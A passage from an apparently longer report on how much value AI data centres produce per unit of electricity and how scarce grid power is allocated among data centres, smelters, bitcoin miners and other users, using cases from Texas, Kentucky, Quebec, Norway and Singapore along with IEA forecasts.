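| Manufacturing, mining, construction and farming (2023) | $4.7 trillion | 7,600 TWh | $0.60 |
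| Computers and electronics (2018) | $290 billion | 38 TWh | $7.60 |
| Chemicals, including raw materials (2018) | $370 billion | 2,050 TWh | $0.18 |
| Metals (2018) | $65 billion | 440 TWh | $0.15 |
| Paper (2018) | $58 billion | 590 TWh | $0.10 |

American metal makers add more value per kWh than the revenue given above for steel because they mostly melt scrap, which takes far less energy than starting from ore. The table has no row for transport because the accounts include hauliers and airlines but not households driving their own cars, which use most of the fuel. Dividing the sector's value added by all transport fuel would therefore give a meaningless figure.

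Service businesses produce almost $7 of value added per kilowatt-hour, several times OpenAI's revenue per kilowatt-hour. A law firm, for example, sells the time of highly paid people and needs energy for little more than lights, heating and laptops. AI companies use a lot of energy by service-sector standards, and their value per joule is high only compared with metals, chemicals and transport.

### The value of lost load

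Economists have a separate reason to divide value by electricity. Grid planners need to know how much to spend on preventing power cuts, so they estimate the value of lost load, which is the cost to customers of each kilowatt-hour that they wanted and didn't get. The cheapest method assumes that a business without power produces nothing:

value of lost load = sector's value added ÷ sector's electricity use

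*The value of supply security* (de Nooij, Koopmans and Bijvoet, 2007) estimates value added per kWh of electricity in the Netherlands, using data for 2001. The figure was €1.87 for manufacturing, €7.94 for services, €12.42 for transport, and more than €33 each for construction and government. Households have no value added, so the paper prices the leisure time that people lose in a power cut, which gives €16.38 per kWh.

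Some of these results reflect the method more than any dependence on electricity. Dutch lorries run on diesel and builders do much of their work by hand, so a power cut wouldn't stop most of what they do. Dividing each sector's entire output by the small amount of electricity it uses gives a very high value per kWh. The method also ignores work that people catch up on the next day, which makes the estimates too high, and damage such as metal freezing solid in a smelter, which makes them too low.

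Surveys don't have to assume that a power cut stops all production. The consultancy London Economics (2013) asked British customers how much compensation they would want for losing power for an hour on a winter weekday evening. Households wanted about £10 per kWh and small businesses about £35. For large industrial users, the consultancy used value added instead and estimated around £1.40 per kWh.

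These households paid perhaps 15 pence for a kilowatt-hour at the time. They wanted about 70 times as much in compensation for losing one because a power cut stops everything at once and without notice, including the lights and the boiler's pump. The value of lost load is the right measure for deciding how reliable a grid should be, but it is a poor guide to who should get a new power plant's output, because nobody proposes cutting off households to supply a data centre.

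### The compute heat rate

In *Who Gets the Megawatt?* (2026), Hans Royal, an energy specialist at the equipment maker Schneider Electric, tries to measure directly how much AI companies could pay for electricity. His "compute heat rate" is the highest electricity price at which AI work would still be worth running. It averages about $6,350 per megawatt-hour ($6.35 per kWh) across types of AI work, and ranges from $250 for the cheapest inference to more than $74,000 for the most expensive work. He estimates that an aluminium smelter has to shut at $60 to $80 per megawatt-hour, and concludes that data centres can outbid heavy industry by a factor of 40 to 100.

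Royal's *GPT-5.5 Just Dropped and the Compute Heat Rate Just Jumped* (2026) works through an example. OpenAI charged $30 per million tokens of output for its GPT-5.5 model. Royal assumes that one Nvidia B200 chip writes 2,500 tokens a second, or 9 million an hour, and so earns $270. The chip draws 1 kilowatt, which he multiplies by 1.3 for the building. He then subtracts other costs and requires a 30% margin. He doesn't state the other costs in the example, but about $5 an hour reproduces his answer:

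($270 ÷ 1.3 − $5) ÷ 1.3 kWh = $156 per kWh, or $156,000 per MWh

This can't describe what OpenAI as a company could pay, because no company can spend more on electricity than it earns. The comparison with actual revenue is stark:

| Per megawatt-hour | |
|---|---|
| Royal's limit for GPT-5.5 | $156,000 |
| Royal's limit for leading models, early 2026 | $53,650 |
| Royal's limit for all AI work, early 2026 | $6,350 |
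| Expected revenue at the Louisiana site, if it did only inference | $5,400 |
| Anthropic's whole revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $1,540 to $3,840 |
| OpenAI's whole revenue, 2025 | $1,200 |

The fifth and sixth rows show revenue before costs, yet are still below Royal's average for all AI work. The Louisiana figure comes from Parekh, who cites investors' and analysts' estimates that the site could earn $1.3 billion a month. Renting the chips would cost about $200 million. Applying Royal's 30% margin to those numbers gives a limit of about $3,300 per MWh for a site that does no training. If training took two-thirds of the electricity, the site's revenue would be about $1,800 per MWh, in line with Anthropic's results.

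Several assumptions explain the gap. Royal prices every token at the full public rate, though many people use ChatGPT for free or pay a flat subscription. He counts the chip's own power and the building's overhead but leaves out the rest of the server. Using Epoch AI's multiplier of 2.44 instead of 1.3 lowers the GPT-5.5 figure to $83,000. He also assumes that every token a chip can produce is sold, but Doubleword says its difficulty is finding buyers for tokens, not producing them. The leading companies may well have too little computing instead, since Anthropic's filing, as quoted by Global Data Center Hub, describes customer demand that exceeds the available computing. Including what customers pay for input tokens, which Royal's example omits, would raise his result.

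Royal's most serious omission is the cost of creating the model. If anybody could rent a chip for $5 an hour and earn $270 with it, competitors would do so until the price of tokens collapsed. They can't, because OpenAI owns the model. Most of the $270 is a return on research and training, but Royal counts it as money available for electricity.

The estimates also vary widely. An earlier post by Royal, in *The Compute Heat Rate*, gave an average of about $3,270, half the later figure. New Project Media's *Hans Royal's Compute Heat Rate illustrates what a megawatt is worth* reports a limit of $263,000 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, while Parekh quotes Royal's third-quarter figure for the most advanced laboratories as $12,791. The value of electricity to the same companies did not fall twentyfold in one summer, so the two figures must rest on different assumptions.

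Royal accepts that nobody will pay $156,000 for a megawatt-hour. He uses the metric to predict who would switch off first if electricity prices rose, and his prediction is probably right. A smelter would close well before the price reached $500 per MWh, while electricity at that price would still take less than half of OpenAI's revenue. If we use OpenAI's revenue instead of Royal's average, the AI company's value per megawatt-hour is still 15 to 20 times the smelter's.

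His limit for smelters is also questionable because it depends on the price of metal. If a smelter sells a tonne for $3,000 and spends $1,200 on oxide, carbon, wages and repairs, it has $1,800 left for the 14 MWh of electricity that the tonne requires, so it can keep running at power prices up to about $130 per MWh. At $2,200 a tonne, the limit falls to $71. A new smelter's limit is lower because it also has to repay its construction costs. S&P Global reported that the chief financial officer of the aluminium company Alcoa was looking for power at $30 to $40 per MWh and said that data centres were paying more than $100, about three times as much.

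The size of the limit also affects when data centres would pause work. PJM, which runs the grid for 13 American states and Washington, DC, cited Royal's figures in a May 2026 paper, according to New Project Media. PJM suggested that at prices near $10,000 per MWh, data centres could find it worthwhile to pause their less valuable AI work. If the real limits are closer to what the companies earn, some data centres would pause at a much lower price. That price also differs between machines in the same building, because a training run can wait a few hours with little harm, whereas cutting off paying customers could lose them for good.

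*Bits-to-Watts* (Billimoria and Byers, 2026) starts from what customers pay to rent computers, which is a sounder basis. It estimates the short-run value of electricity for more than 75 types of rented machine, and finds that this value varies widely by region, time and reliability of service. The rental prices above suggest a value of $1,100 to $1,800 per MWh for common AI chips, which is roughly what an owner would lose by switching off a chip that a customer wanted to rent. Someone deciding whether to buy the chip could afford to pay much less for electricity, because the rent would also have to cover the hardware.

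### Average and marginal value

Almost all the figures so far are averages, so they can't show who should get the next unit of power. That depends on the marginal value, which is the value of one more unit. Water is worth more than diamonds in total, because nobody can live without it. But most people already have plenty, so one more litre is worth less to them than one more diamond.

A law firm that can buy all the electricity it wants at $0.10 per kWh will use more until another kWh is worth only $0.10 to it. Its value added might average $7 per kWh, but it wouldn't pay $7 for one more, because it already has enough light. A smelter buying at the same price gets the same value from one more kWh, though its average is far lower. This marginal value differs between customers only where something stops them from buying as much as they want at the going price.

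Many AI companies are in that position because they have to wait for grid connections and chips. Parekh estimates that opening the Louisiana site a month early would be worth an extra $1.3 billion, which is the marginal value for one company. That is $5.40 per kWh before costs, and most of it would pay for the model and the chips.

The marginal value for the whole industry is lower, because a company can gain customers by taking them from a rival but the industry can't. Selling more AI to the same customers means cutting the price. With a price elasticity of 1.1, about the highest of the estimates for AI models, the price has to fall by 47% for customers to buy twice as much:

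2^(−1/1.1) = 0.53

2 × 0.53 = 1.07 times the old revenue

If OpenAI's sales followed this rule, doubling its computing with no change in efficiency would add 16.6 TWh of electricity use and about $1.3 billion of revenue. That is $0.08 per extra kWh, about what a bitcoin miner earns. With an elasticity of 0.7, revenue would fall. Customers would still value the last unit of extra computing at its price, about $0.64 per kWh, so their benefit would be larger than the gain in OpenAI's sales.

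OpenAI's revenue per kWh didn't fall like this between 2023 and 2025, even though its capacity grew more than ninefold. Better models and new uses increased demand about as fast as the company added computers.

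## Who gets electricity when there is not enough for everyone?

Scarce electricity goes to whoever pays the most, whoever asked first, or whoever a government chooses. Selling to the highest bidder is the only method that directly favours a high value per joule, though imperfectly, because a bid depends on how much money a buyer has as well as what the power is worth to them. In a queue, a buyer's place doesn't depend on value. A government can rank applicants by value, but it may care more about jobs or exports. Most places combine these methods. In Texas, for example, a data centre pays a market price for its energy but has to wait for the grid operator's approval before it can buy any.

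### Why data centres can outbid other users

In a typical wholesale market, power plants offer electricity at various prices, and the grid operator accepts the cheapest offers until it has met demand. The most expensive offer it accepts sets the price paid to all the plants it chose. When power runs short, the price climbs until some users stop buying. Large users often avoid price swings by signing contracts for ten or twenty years, but they still compete on price, because the seller can choose among buyers.

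Data centres are rarely the first to stop buying, because electricity is a small part of their costs. A site under construction in Hawesville, Kentucky, gives a rough idea of how small. TeraWulf, the developer, told the state that the site would draw 482 megawatts and that its buildings would cost $3.5 billion to $4 billion. Anthropic has leased it for 20 years and will spend about $10 billion on servers. TeraWulf expects a 3% local tax on its electricity purchases to raise about $7 million a year, so the electricity would cost about $233 million:

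$233 million ÷ (482 MW × 8,760 hours) = $55 per MWh

If the servers last five years and the buildings twenty, the main yearly costs, leaving out interest, staff and repairs, are:

| Hawesville data centre | Cost per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | $2,000 million | 83% |
| Electricity | $233 million | 10% |
| Buildings | $188 million | 8% |

Interest at 10% would lower electricity's share of the site's total costs to about 7%, close to the 6% estimated earlier from chip rental prices. Doubling the price of power would raise total costs by a tenth or less. Delay costs far more, because each month that finished servers sit without power uses up about $167 million of their value, assuming a five-year life. That would pay for more than eight months of electricity.

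An aluminium smelter can afford a much smaller increase in power prices. At $55 per megawatt-hour, the 14 MWh needed to make a tonne of aluminium cost $770, about a quarter of the metal's sale price at the start of 2026. Doubling the power price would raise that share to about half.

A high bid for electricity doesn't prove that its use is highly valuable, though. Anthropic's computing bill in 2025 was larger than its revenue, so investors were paying for part of its electricity in the hope of later profits. If they are wrong, the electricity will have gone to a use worth less than the one it replaced.

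### How a Kentucky smelter became a data centre

The Hawesville site was an aluminium smelter from 1969 until 2022, when its owner, Century Aluminum, shut it, blaming energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. More than 600 people lost their jobs. Century later won a federal grant of up to $500 million towards a new smelter, which Kentucky's government expected to be built in the state. *Heavy industry competes with AI for grid access* (Plautz, 2026) reports that the company chose Oklahoma instead in January 2026. Century then announced the sale of Hawesville to TeraWulf, keeping a minority stake (Century Aluminum, *Hawesville to be redeveloped into high tech campus*, 2026).

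TeraWulf was mainly buying a grid connection. The site already had high-voltage lines and a working substation, which can take years to get elsewhere. The trade site Metalnomist's *Century Hawesville Aluminum Smelter Sale Signals a Shift From Metal to Data* (2026) gives the price as $200 million. If that is right, the price was about $415,000 per megawatt of connection, and 1.5% of what TeraWulf and Anthropic plan to spend there.

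The smelter closed in 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, so the data centre did not take power from a working plant. The smelter's lines stood almost unused for more than three years, and TeraWulf says Big Rivers, the local power cooperative, lost about $40 million in transmission fees over that time. The sale ended any chance of restarting the smelter, so data centres affected the industry's possible recovery here more than its decline.

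That decline started long before AI. Gallucci writes in *US aluminum producers need cheap, clean power* that the United States had 33 smelters in 1980, many of which ran on cheap power from public dams. The Aluminum Association, the industry's trade body, mostly blames the federal restructuring of energy markets that began in 1977, after which industrial power prices rose. During the West Coast power crisis of 2000 and 2001, some smelters could earn more by reselling their contracted electricity than by making metal, and several never reopened. After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, cheap Chinese metal pushed down prices worldwide.

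American smelters' aluminium output fell from 3.7 million tonnes in 2000 to 670,000 in 2024. At 14 MWh a tonne, that decline freed about 42 TWh of electricity a year, roughly the amount that American data centres added to their annual demand in 2025 alone.

Competition from data centres for electricity matters more to companies that want to build or reopen smelters. The Aluminum Association estimates that a new smelter needs a 20-year contract at no more than $40 per MWh, and that restarting an idle one would require a similar contract. Gallucci reports that new American wind and solar projects were selling power for $50 to $60 per MWh, while Microsoft and other technology companies were willing to pay over $100 for nuclear and gas power. If the price rose by $10 per MWh, a smelter making 600,000 tonnes a year would pay an extra $84 million a year. The same increase would cost the Hawesville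 data centre $42 million, less than 2% of its yearly costs.

Alcoa's finance chief, Molly Beerman, told investors that the company's existing smelters weren't competing directly with data centres for electricity, but that any new smelter would struggle to compete with them, S&P Global reported.

By January 2026, tariffs had raised American metal prices enough that a smelter could, in theory, pay another $150 per MWh for electricity. But a new smelter takes decades to earn back its $4 billion or $5 billion cost, and a president can remove a tariff in a day, so lenders probably give the extra revenue little weight.

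Century's Oklahoma partner is Emirates Global Aluminium, which was already planning a smelter there that would be the country's first new one since 1980. In January 2026 neither company had a final power contract, and in February they still only expected to get a good one. Their advantage is political as well as economic, because Oklahoma has cheap wind power and had offered Emirates Global Aluminium more than $275 million in incentives, including discounts on electricity. Annie Sartor of the advocacy group Industrious Labs told Gallucci that nearly all smelters outside the United States have some form of government backing. In Quebec, the price a smelter pays for power often follows the price of aluminium, so the public utility earns less in bad years and more in good ones.

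Alcoa has been trying to sell ten former smelter sites to take advantage of demand from data centres, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alcoa Is Close to a Deal to Sell Smelter Site to Bitcoin* (2026). In April 2026 Alcoa was close to selling one of them, Massena East in New York State, to the bitcoin mining company NYDIG.

Selling electricity to the highest bidder can favour the use that earns less revenue per joule. For example, a bitcoin miner earns less than half as much revenue per kilowatt-hour as a smelter, but it can pay about $50 per MWh for electricity, while a new smelter can pay only about $40.

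### Bitcoin mines that switched to AI

TeraWulf began as a bitcoin miner. Mining companies had spent years looking for cheap power and large grid connections, and from 2024 many found that AI companies would pay far more for both.

Core Scientific, a large American miner, agreed in 2024 to house about 200 megawatts of machines for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. It expected about $3.5 billion over 12 years:

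$3.5 billion ÷ 12 ÷ (200 MW × 8,760 hours) = $0.17 per kWh

That is twice a miner's usual revenue, and CoreWeave supplies the chips and pays for the electricity. Another miner, IREN, bought the chips itself. In November 2025 it signed a five-year, $9.7 billion contract with Microsoft for 200 megawatts of computing in Texas, or $1.11 per kWh. IREN had to spend about $5.8 billion on equipment to fulfil it, so much of the difference between the two contracts is payment for chips.

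Converting a site from cryptocurrency mining to AI reuses the land and the grid connection, but not much else. Mining machines can run in simple sheds with fans and can stop for an hour without causing problems. TeraWulf budgets $9.5 million to $10 million per megawatt of computing for AI buildings, excluding servers.

Converting a bitcoin mine to an AI site also makes it harder for the grid to reduce demand when power is expensive. Miners switch off readily at those times because they lose only a few cents per kWh by stopping. In August 2023, during a Texas heatwave, the mining company Riot earned about $32 million in credits for cutting its electricity use, more than three times the value of the bitcoin it mined that month. An AI company that earns over a dollar per kWh needs a much higher price to switch off.

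### The queue in Texas

A company that wants to connect a large site needs permission from the local grid operator, and money alone doesn't always shorten the wait. Texas is the most extreme case. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, had 63 GW of requests from large users at the end of 2024. By November 2025 it had 226 GW, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By the following spring the total had passed 410 GW, partly because of requests filed through one utility, Oncor, according to RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026).

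By June 2026, developers had asked to connect sites totalling more than 438 GW to the Texas grid, almost 90% of it for data centres (ERCOT, 2026). The grid's record demand was 85.5 GW, in August 2023. If all those sites ran at 48% of capacity, the world average for data centres, they would use about 1,840 TWh a year, or 44% of all the electricity used in the United States.

Most of the projects requesting power in Texas will never be built. ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy, grid regulators are close* (2026) reports that ERCOT, the state's grid operator, says its own forecasts are wrong. They took the requests at face value and implied that Texas would need to more than quadruple its energy production in six years. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* points out that a developer can have land and a request for power but no customer, financing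 or workable design.

Speculative requests for power make sense for applicants because applying costs little compared with what a connected site is worth. Texas set a minimum study fee of $100,000 in 2025, while a gigawatt of connection would be worth over $400 million at the reported Hawesville price. A company that needs one site can apply in five places and build wherever it gets an answer first, and a developer with no customer can try to get a connection and then sell the site.

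Such requests also delay serious projects. ERCOT used to study applications one at a time, and each new project could invalidate earlier studies. Suppose a power line has room for 400 MW and two developers want 300 MW each. The engineers tell the second developer that its site needs a new line. If the first developer then withdraws, the second no longer needs the new line, and the engineers have to redo the study. With hundreds of projects, the repeated studies caused long delays.

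Under rules that Texas regulators approved in June 2026, ERCOT will study projects of 75 MW or more together in batches. Those that completed certain earlier studies keep the capacity they were promised. The rest of the batch shares whatever else the grid can carry, so a project may get all of its request, part of it or nothing until a later round. Vegas (2026), in *ERCOT Update*, gave a preliminary count for the first batch, called Batch Zero:

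| Status on 28 July 2026 | Projects | GW |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible, with capacity already promised | 150 | 65 |
| Eligible, with capacity still to be allocated | 127 | 114 |
| Eligible, treatment undecided | 49 | 25 |
| Left out, no technical model submitted | 47 | 20 |
| Left out, no qualifying study | 315 | 274 |

The entry requirements removed nearly 60% of the requested power, but the eligible projects still added up to more than twice the state's record demand. Developers who receive an offer in spring 2027 will have to post financial security and prove that they control their land, with a deadline planned for June. Those who do will each get a yearly allowance of power for 2028 to 2032.

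Governor Greg Abbott added another test on 3 August 2026 by ordering an audit of all data centres in the approval process. ERCOT stopped letting data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more take the final step, switching on. In a presentation that month, ERCOT (2026) counted 17 sites that had completed every other step and together planned to draw 6.6 GW within five years.

The audit checks for signs that a project is real. Depending on how a project qualified, its developer may have to show a deed or lease, contracts with builders, orders for equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive, and a customer who will use the power. Some developers must also disclose any "substantially similar" requests, which reveals when a company has asked for the same power in several places. Of the 290 technical models from applicants that ERCOT had reviewed, only about 18% were acceptable the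 first time.

In September, ERCOT told utilities which projects it had provisionally accepted and warned that any of them could still fail verification (ERCOT, *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers*, 2026). The audit results are due on 10 December. State environmental regulators had also paused their reviews of data centre permits but had resumed them by mid-November (Rains, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, 2026). Those permits are separate from ERCOT's approvals.

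These tests favour projects that are ready to build, whatever their value per joule. A chatbot company and a bitcoin miner with the same paperwork have the same claim. But the deposits and early equipment orders help companies with plenty of cash, so the reformed queue works a little more like a market than the old one did. Other American grids may follow, because the federal energy regulator has ordered six of them to justify or change how they connect large users, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Development*.

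### When governments choose

Hydro-Québec, the public utility in Quebec, once had to supply almost any industrial customer that asked. It first tried ranking customers in 2019, after cheap hydropower attracted a rush of bitcoin miners. The province's energy regulator set aside 300 MW for them and told Hydro-Québec to score bids by jobs, wages and investment per megawatt, with some credit for reusing waste heat. Few miners qualified. By late 2022 about 270 MW was still unclaimed, and Hydro-Québec asked to use it for other customers.

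Quebec extended the idea to all industry in 2023. A new law let the government decide on any request for 5 MW or more, considering the grid's capacity and each project's economic, social and environmental effects. Requests totaled more than 20,000 MW, and that November the government allocated 956 MW to 11 projects.

The largest share, 354 MW, or more than a third of the power, went to a battery factory planned by the Swedish company Northvolt. Northvolt filed for bankruptcy in Sweden in March 2025, and Quebec withdrew its support for the factory later that year. A queue or an auction could also have given power to a company that turned out to be unable to use it, but here the government had put public money into the project as well.

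The result of a ranking per megawatt depends on which benefit officials count. Hawesville shows how much this can matter, because a smelter and a data centre have both had a claim to the same connection:

| Benefit per megawatt | Smelter | Data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent jobs | 1.2 | 0.2, plus Anthropic's own staff |
| Investment | $5 million | $28 million to $29 million |
| Yearly revenue | $1.8 million | $10.5 million |

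The smelter's job figure is the number of jobs lost in 2022, and its investment figure is based on the $5 billion plant that Century planned. The revenue figures are those given earlier, $0.21 per kWh for aluminium and $1.20 per kWh for OpenAI. A government would choose the smelter if it counted only jobs, and the data centre if it counted only investment or revenue. Quebec's rules for miners used both jobs and investment, so the choice there would have depended on how much weight each was given.

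British Columbia first sorts applicants for electricity by industry. In December 2022 it stopped new connections for cryptocurrency mining, which put 21 projects totalling about 1,400 MW on hold. Conifex, a timber company that wanted to host cryptocurrency miners, sued and lost. In 2025 the province announced plans to make the ban permanent and limit data centres to 400 MW every two years, with 300 MW for AI and 100 MW for other computing. Data centre companies have to compete for this power, while mines, gas plants and factories go through the ordinary process. The limit protects the industries the province prefers, even if a data centre would pay more for the same power.

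Norway has moved more slowly, because its grid companies have a legal duty to connect customers without favouring any of them. The drawbacks became obvious in 2023, when the ammunition maker Nammo wanted to expand to supply Ukraine and learned that a new data centre for TikTok had already reserved the spare capacity near its factory. Grid companies now check whether a project has a site, a schedule and a believable plan, and can take back capacity if it stalls. These rules remove weak projects but wouldn't have helped Nammo, since the data centre was a genuine project. The government was willing to judge value directly for cryptocurrency, and in 2025 it proposed a temporary ban on new mines that use the most energy-intensive method, on the grounds that they bring few jobs and little income.

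Singapore has little land and imports nearly all its fuel. The government stopped approving new data centres in 2019, and in 2020 the existing ones used about 7% of the country's electricity. When approvals resumed in 2022, the government held a competition for a small amount of capacity. More than 20 applicants sent proposals, and four won a total of about 80 MW. They had to achieve a PUE of 1.3 or lower and show what they would add to the economy. A second competition opened in December 2025, offering at least 200 MW and requiring cleaner energy.

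A PUE limit cuts wasted energy but does not measure value per joule. Computers in a well-cooled building can still do worthless calculations, so Singapore also needed its economic test. Its limits also moved some demand across the strait to Johor, Malaysia, where many developers built data centers close enough to serve customers in Singapore.

### Connections that can be cut

A grid has spare capacity outside the busiest hours. In Texas, demand averages around 55 GW, about 30 GW below the record. A flexible connection lets a data centre use this spare capacity if it agrees to cut back when the grid is full.

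ERCOT now lets large users in Batch Zero sign up to take power before all the new lines they need are ready. In exchange, they connect their controls to ERCOT's dispatch system, which automatically lowers their use when local lines are overloaded. Companies that build their own generation can also connect larger loads, because they need less from the grid.

AI companies have a strong reason to accept such terms. Suppose that a 100 MW site has to halve its use for 50 hours a year, and that it earns $1,200 per MWh, like OpenAI in 2025:

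Revenue lost each year: 50 MW × 50 hours × $1,200 = $3 million

Revenue from opening a year earlier: 100 MW × 8,760 hours × $1,200 = $1.05 billion

Both figures are before costs, and the first is too low if angry customers leave. But the company would gain from the deal even if it opened only a few days earlier. A flexible connection also favours high-value uses during a shortage. British households wanted about £10 in compensation for each kilowatt-hour lost in a power cut, several times what OpenAI earns per kilowatt-hour, so it makes sense to cut the data centre's power first.

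TeraWulf's contract at Hawesville requires Big Rivers to cut off power to the data centre before its rural customers in the most serious grid emergencies. That protects those customers from some blackouts, but it won't free much power in an ordinary busy week.

A data centre can meet these obligations without stopping work if it has another source of power. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030, mainly because AI computing causes large, fast swings in demand. Most batteries can cover only a few hours, so a site needs generators for longer cuts. Some American developers plan to run on their own gas plants all the time because they can't get a grid connection soon enough. The IEA calculates that such a site needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand to cover breakdowns and swings, so a 100 MW data centre would need 130 to 170 MW of gas plant. Gas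 turbines are also scarce, so these developers may still have to wait for them.

Smelters have sold this kind of flexibility for longer. In Australia, the government pays Alcoa to stop some production lines for about an hour when the grid is in trouble. In New Zealand, where most power comes from dams, the Tiwai Point smelter is paid to make less metal in dry seasons, Gallucci reports. A dry season can last for months, and few AI companies would leave servers worth billions of dollars idle for that long.

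## Will computing take a growing share of a limited energy supply?

Data centres will probably use about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, up from 1.7% in 2025. After that, their share could keep rising or level off. The electricity supply is growing too. World consumption is rising by about 1,100 TWh a year, according to an IEA forecast in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, and that increase is more than twice what all data centres use in a year. But new power lines and plants take years to build, so the supply in a particular place can be nearly fixed for a while.

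### What limits the supply

For the next few years, the main limits are equipment and grid connections. A company can build a data centre in two or three years, but the IEA reports waits of two to three years for a transformer, about five for a gas turbine, and as long as five to ten for a grid connection in many places. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, so the wait for them is unlikely to shorten soon. The IEA expects data centres to have 15 to 27 GW of their own gas plants by 2030, roughly a tenth of the capacity they will need. Satellite images showed that only about a fifth of these projects in the United States had started clearing land or building.

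Fuel also became scarce in 2026, when conflict in the Middle East disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The world temporarily lost nearly 20% of its supply of liquefied natural gas, which is gas cooled to a liquid for shipping. In the second quarter, wholesale electricity prices in the European Union and Japan were more than 30% higher than a year earlier, the IEA found, while American prices hardly changed. The shock did little to slow computing because the United States, which produces its own gas, and China, which generates most of its power from coal, account for 70% of data centres' electricity use. Bangladesh and Pakistan, which import liquefied gas and could not easily pay the higher price, had to cut their electricity use.

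Over ten or twenty years, factories can expand and governments can approve more power lines. The world's solar panels will generate about 600 TWh more in 2026 than in 2025. Data centres' electricity use would have to grow by about 92 TWh a year to reach the IEA's central projection for 2030. Xinhua's *Hormuz crisis reshapes global energy outlook, accelerates electrification* (2026) reports that nearly 90 GW of nuclear plants were under construction in mid-2026. Running 90% of the time, they would produce about 710 TWh a year, which is more than the total increase the IEA expects from data centres by 2030. Many of the reactors will open after 2030, however.

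Carbon limits are different because governments choose them and can relax them. The IEA projects that data centres' emissions will double to about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, or 2% of the power sector's total. The share is small, but clean power used for computing can't replace coal elsewhere. If 92 TWh of new solar output replaced coal power instead, it would avoid roughly 85 million tonnes of emissions a year.

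Governments have not yet set limits tight enough to force that choice. On present policies the world is heading for at least 2.4°C of warming this century, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA: ‘Largest energy shock in history’ is ‘turbocharging’ electrification* (2026). Warming could still return to 1.5°C by 2100, but only after decades above it. To follow that path, a government would have to build clean power much faster or ration it, and computing would then compete directly with cars and heating for a limited supply.

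### The IEA's four cases

In the IEA's Base Case, yearly shipments of AI chips, the main input to its model, grow 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, and AI sites use about half of all data centres' electricity by the end. The other cases change the demand for AI, the speed of construction or the efficiency of computing:

| Case | 2030 (TWh) | 2035 (TWh) | Share of world electricity, 2030 | Share, 2035 |
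|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | 1,008 | 1,637 | 3.0% | 4.2% |
| Base | 945 | 1,193 | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| High Efficiency | 868 | 1,013 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Headwinds | 833 | 942 | 2.5% | 2.4% |

The 2030 shares use the world electricity total of 33,600 TWh forecast in Down To Earth. The 2035 shares assume a total of about 39,000 TWh. This is derived from PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to 'more than double' by 2030*, which puts data centres at 4.4% of world electricity in the IEA's earlier high case, where they use a little over 1,700 TWh.

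In the Base Case, data centres account for 8.5% of the growth in world electricity use between 2025 and 2030. Their share of total electricity use then almost stops rising, because their growth slows from 14% a year to 5%. This slowdown is the weakest part of the projection, because the shipment forecasts run only about five years ahead and the IEA calls its 2035 figures exploratory.

The Lift-Off Case assumes that people adopt AI faster and that manufacturers and grid companies gradually clear the bottlenecks. In the IEA's 2025 report, this case showed data centres' electricity use tripling to about 1,250 TWh by 2030. The IEA has since lowered that figure by a fifth because it now thinks equipment shortages make such fast growth unlikely before 2030. After 2030, Lift-Off is the only case in which computing's share of electricity rises quickly.

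In the Headwinds Case, AI earns less than investors hoped, local objections and power shortages delay projects, and interest rates or trade barriers may make things worse. Data centres still use almost twice as much electricity in 2035 as in 2025.

The High Efficiency Case assumes the same demand for digital services as the Base Case, but companies use smaller models where they can, improve the large ones and move some work to users' own devices. Data centres use 180 TWh less in 2035 than in the Base Case. In the IEA's tables, businesses' own data centres use 37 TWh that year instead of 234 TWh. This drop is larger than the total saving because the big shared sites use slightly more. The case therefore depends on businesses closing their server rooms, as many did in the 2010s. Some of the saving may also be electricity use that has moved to devices such as phones, which the IEA doesn't count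 under data centres.

### How other forecasts compare

Gartner forecast in November 2025 that the world's data centres would use 980 TWh in 2030, within 4% of the IEA's Base Case. Gartner starts from a lower figure for 2025 than the IEA does, so it expects faster growth, at 17% a year.

Carbon Brief found that the main scenarios in the IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, were close to those of the year before, despite the Hormuz crisis. Euronews cited a figure of roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030 from the new outlook, which is 6% above the April projection of 945 TWh, though rounding may explain some of the difference.

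Forecasts for the United States vary far more. Mytton sets three of them side by side. The last column gives the yearly growth each one needs from the IEA's figure of 224 TWh in 2025:

| Forecast | Year | TWh | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2024 report | 2028 | 325 to 580 | 13% to 37% |
| EPRI, 2026 report | 2030 | 383 to 793 | 11% to 29% |
| IEA, Base Case | 2030 | 426 | 14% |

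American data centres' electricity use grew by 22% in 2025. If it kept growing at that rate, they would use a little over 600 TWh in 2030, just above the 400 to 600 TWh that Mytton expects around the end of the decade. The IEA's figure for American data centres looks low unless shortages slow construction soon.

Limited hardware supply also makes EPRI's highest figure, 793 TWh, hard to reach. At today's average use, it would need about 185 GW of American data centres, compared with 52 GW in 2025. Companies would have to install about 22 GW of computing equipment a year in the United States alone, while analysts think the makers of advanced memory can supply enough for about 25 GW of AI servers a year worldwide through 2027. Because EPRI works from announced projects, speculative applications can also raise its estimate. Mytton is sceptical of high scenarios in general because companies have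 a strong financial reason to improve efficiency.

Data centres account for a larger share of the growth in electricity use in some countries than in others. In the IEA's Base Case, they will account for almost half of the American increase to 2030 if the country's total electricity use rises by 2% a year. In China, with growth of 5% a year, they would account for about 6%. In smaller markets, a single project can invalidate a forecast. The Middle East had 0.4 GW of data centres in 2025, and developers there have proposed almost 10 GW.

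### Chips, money and local opposition

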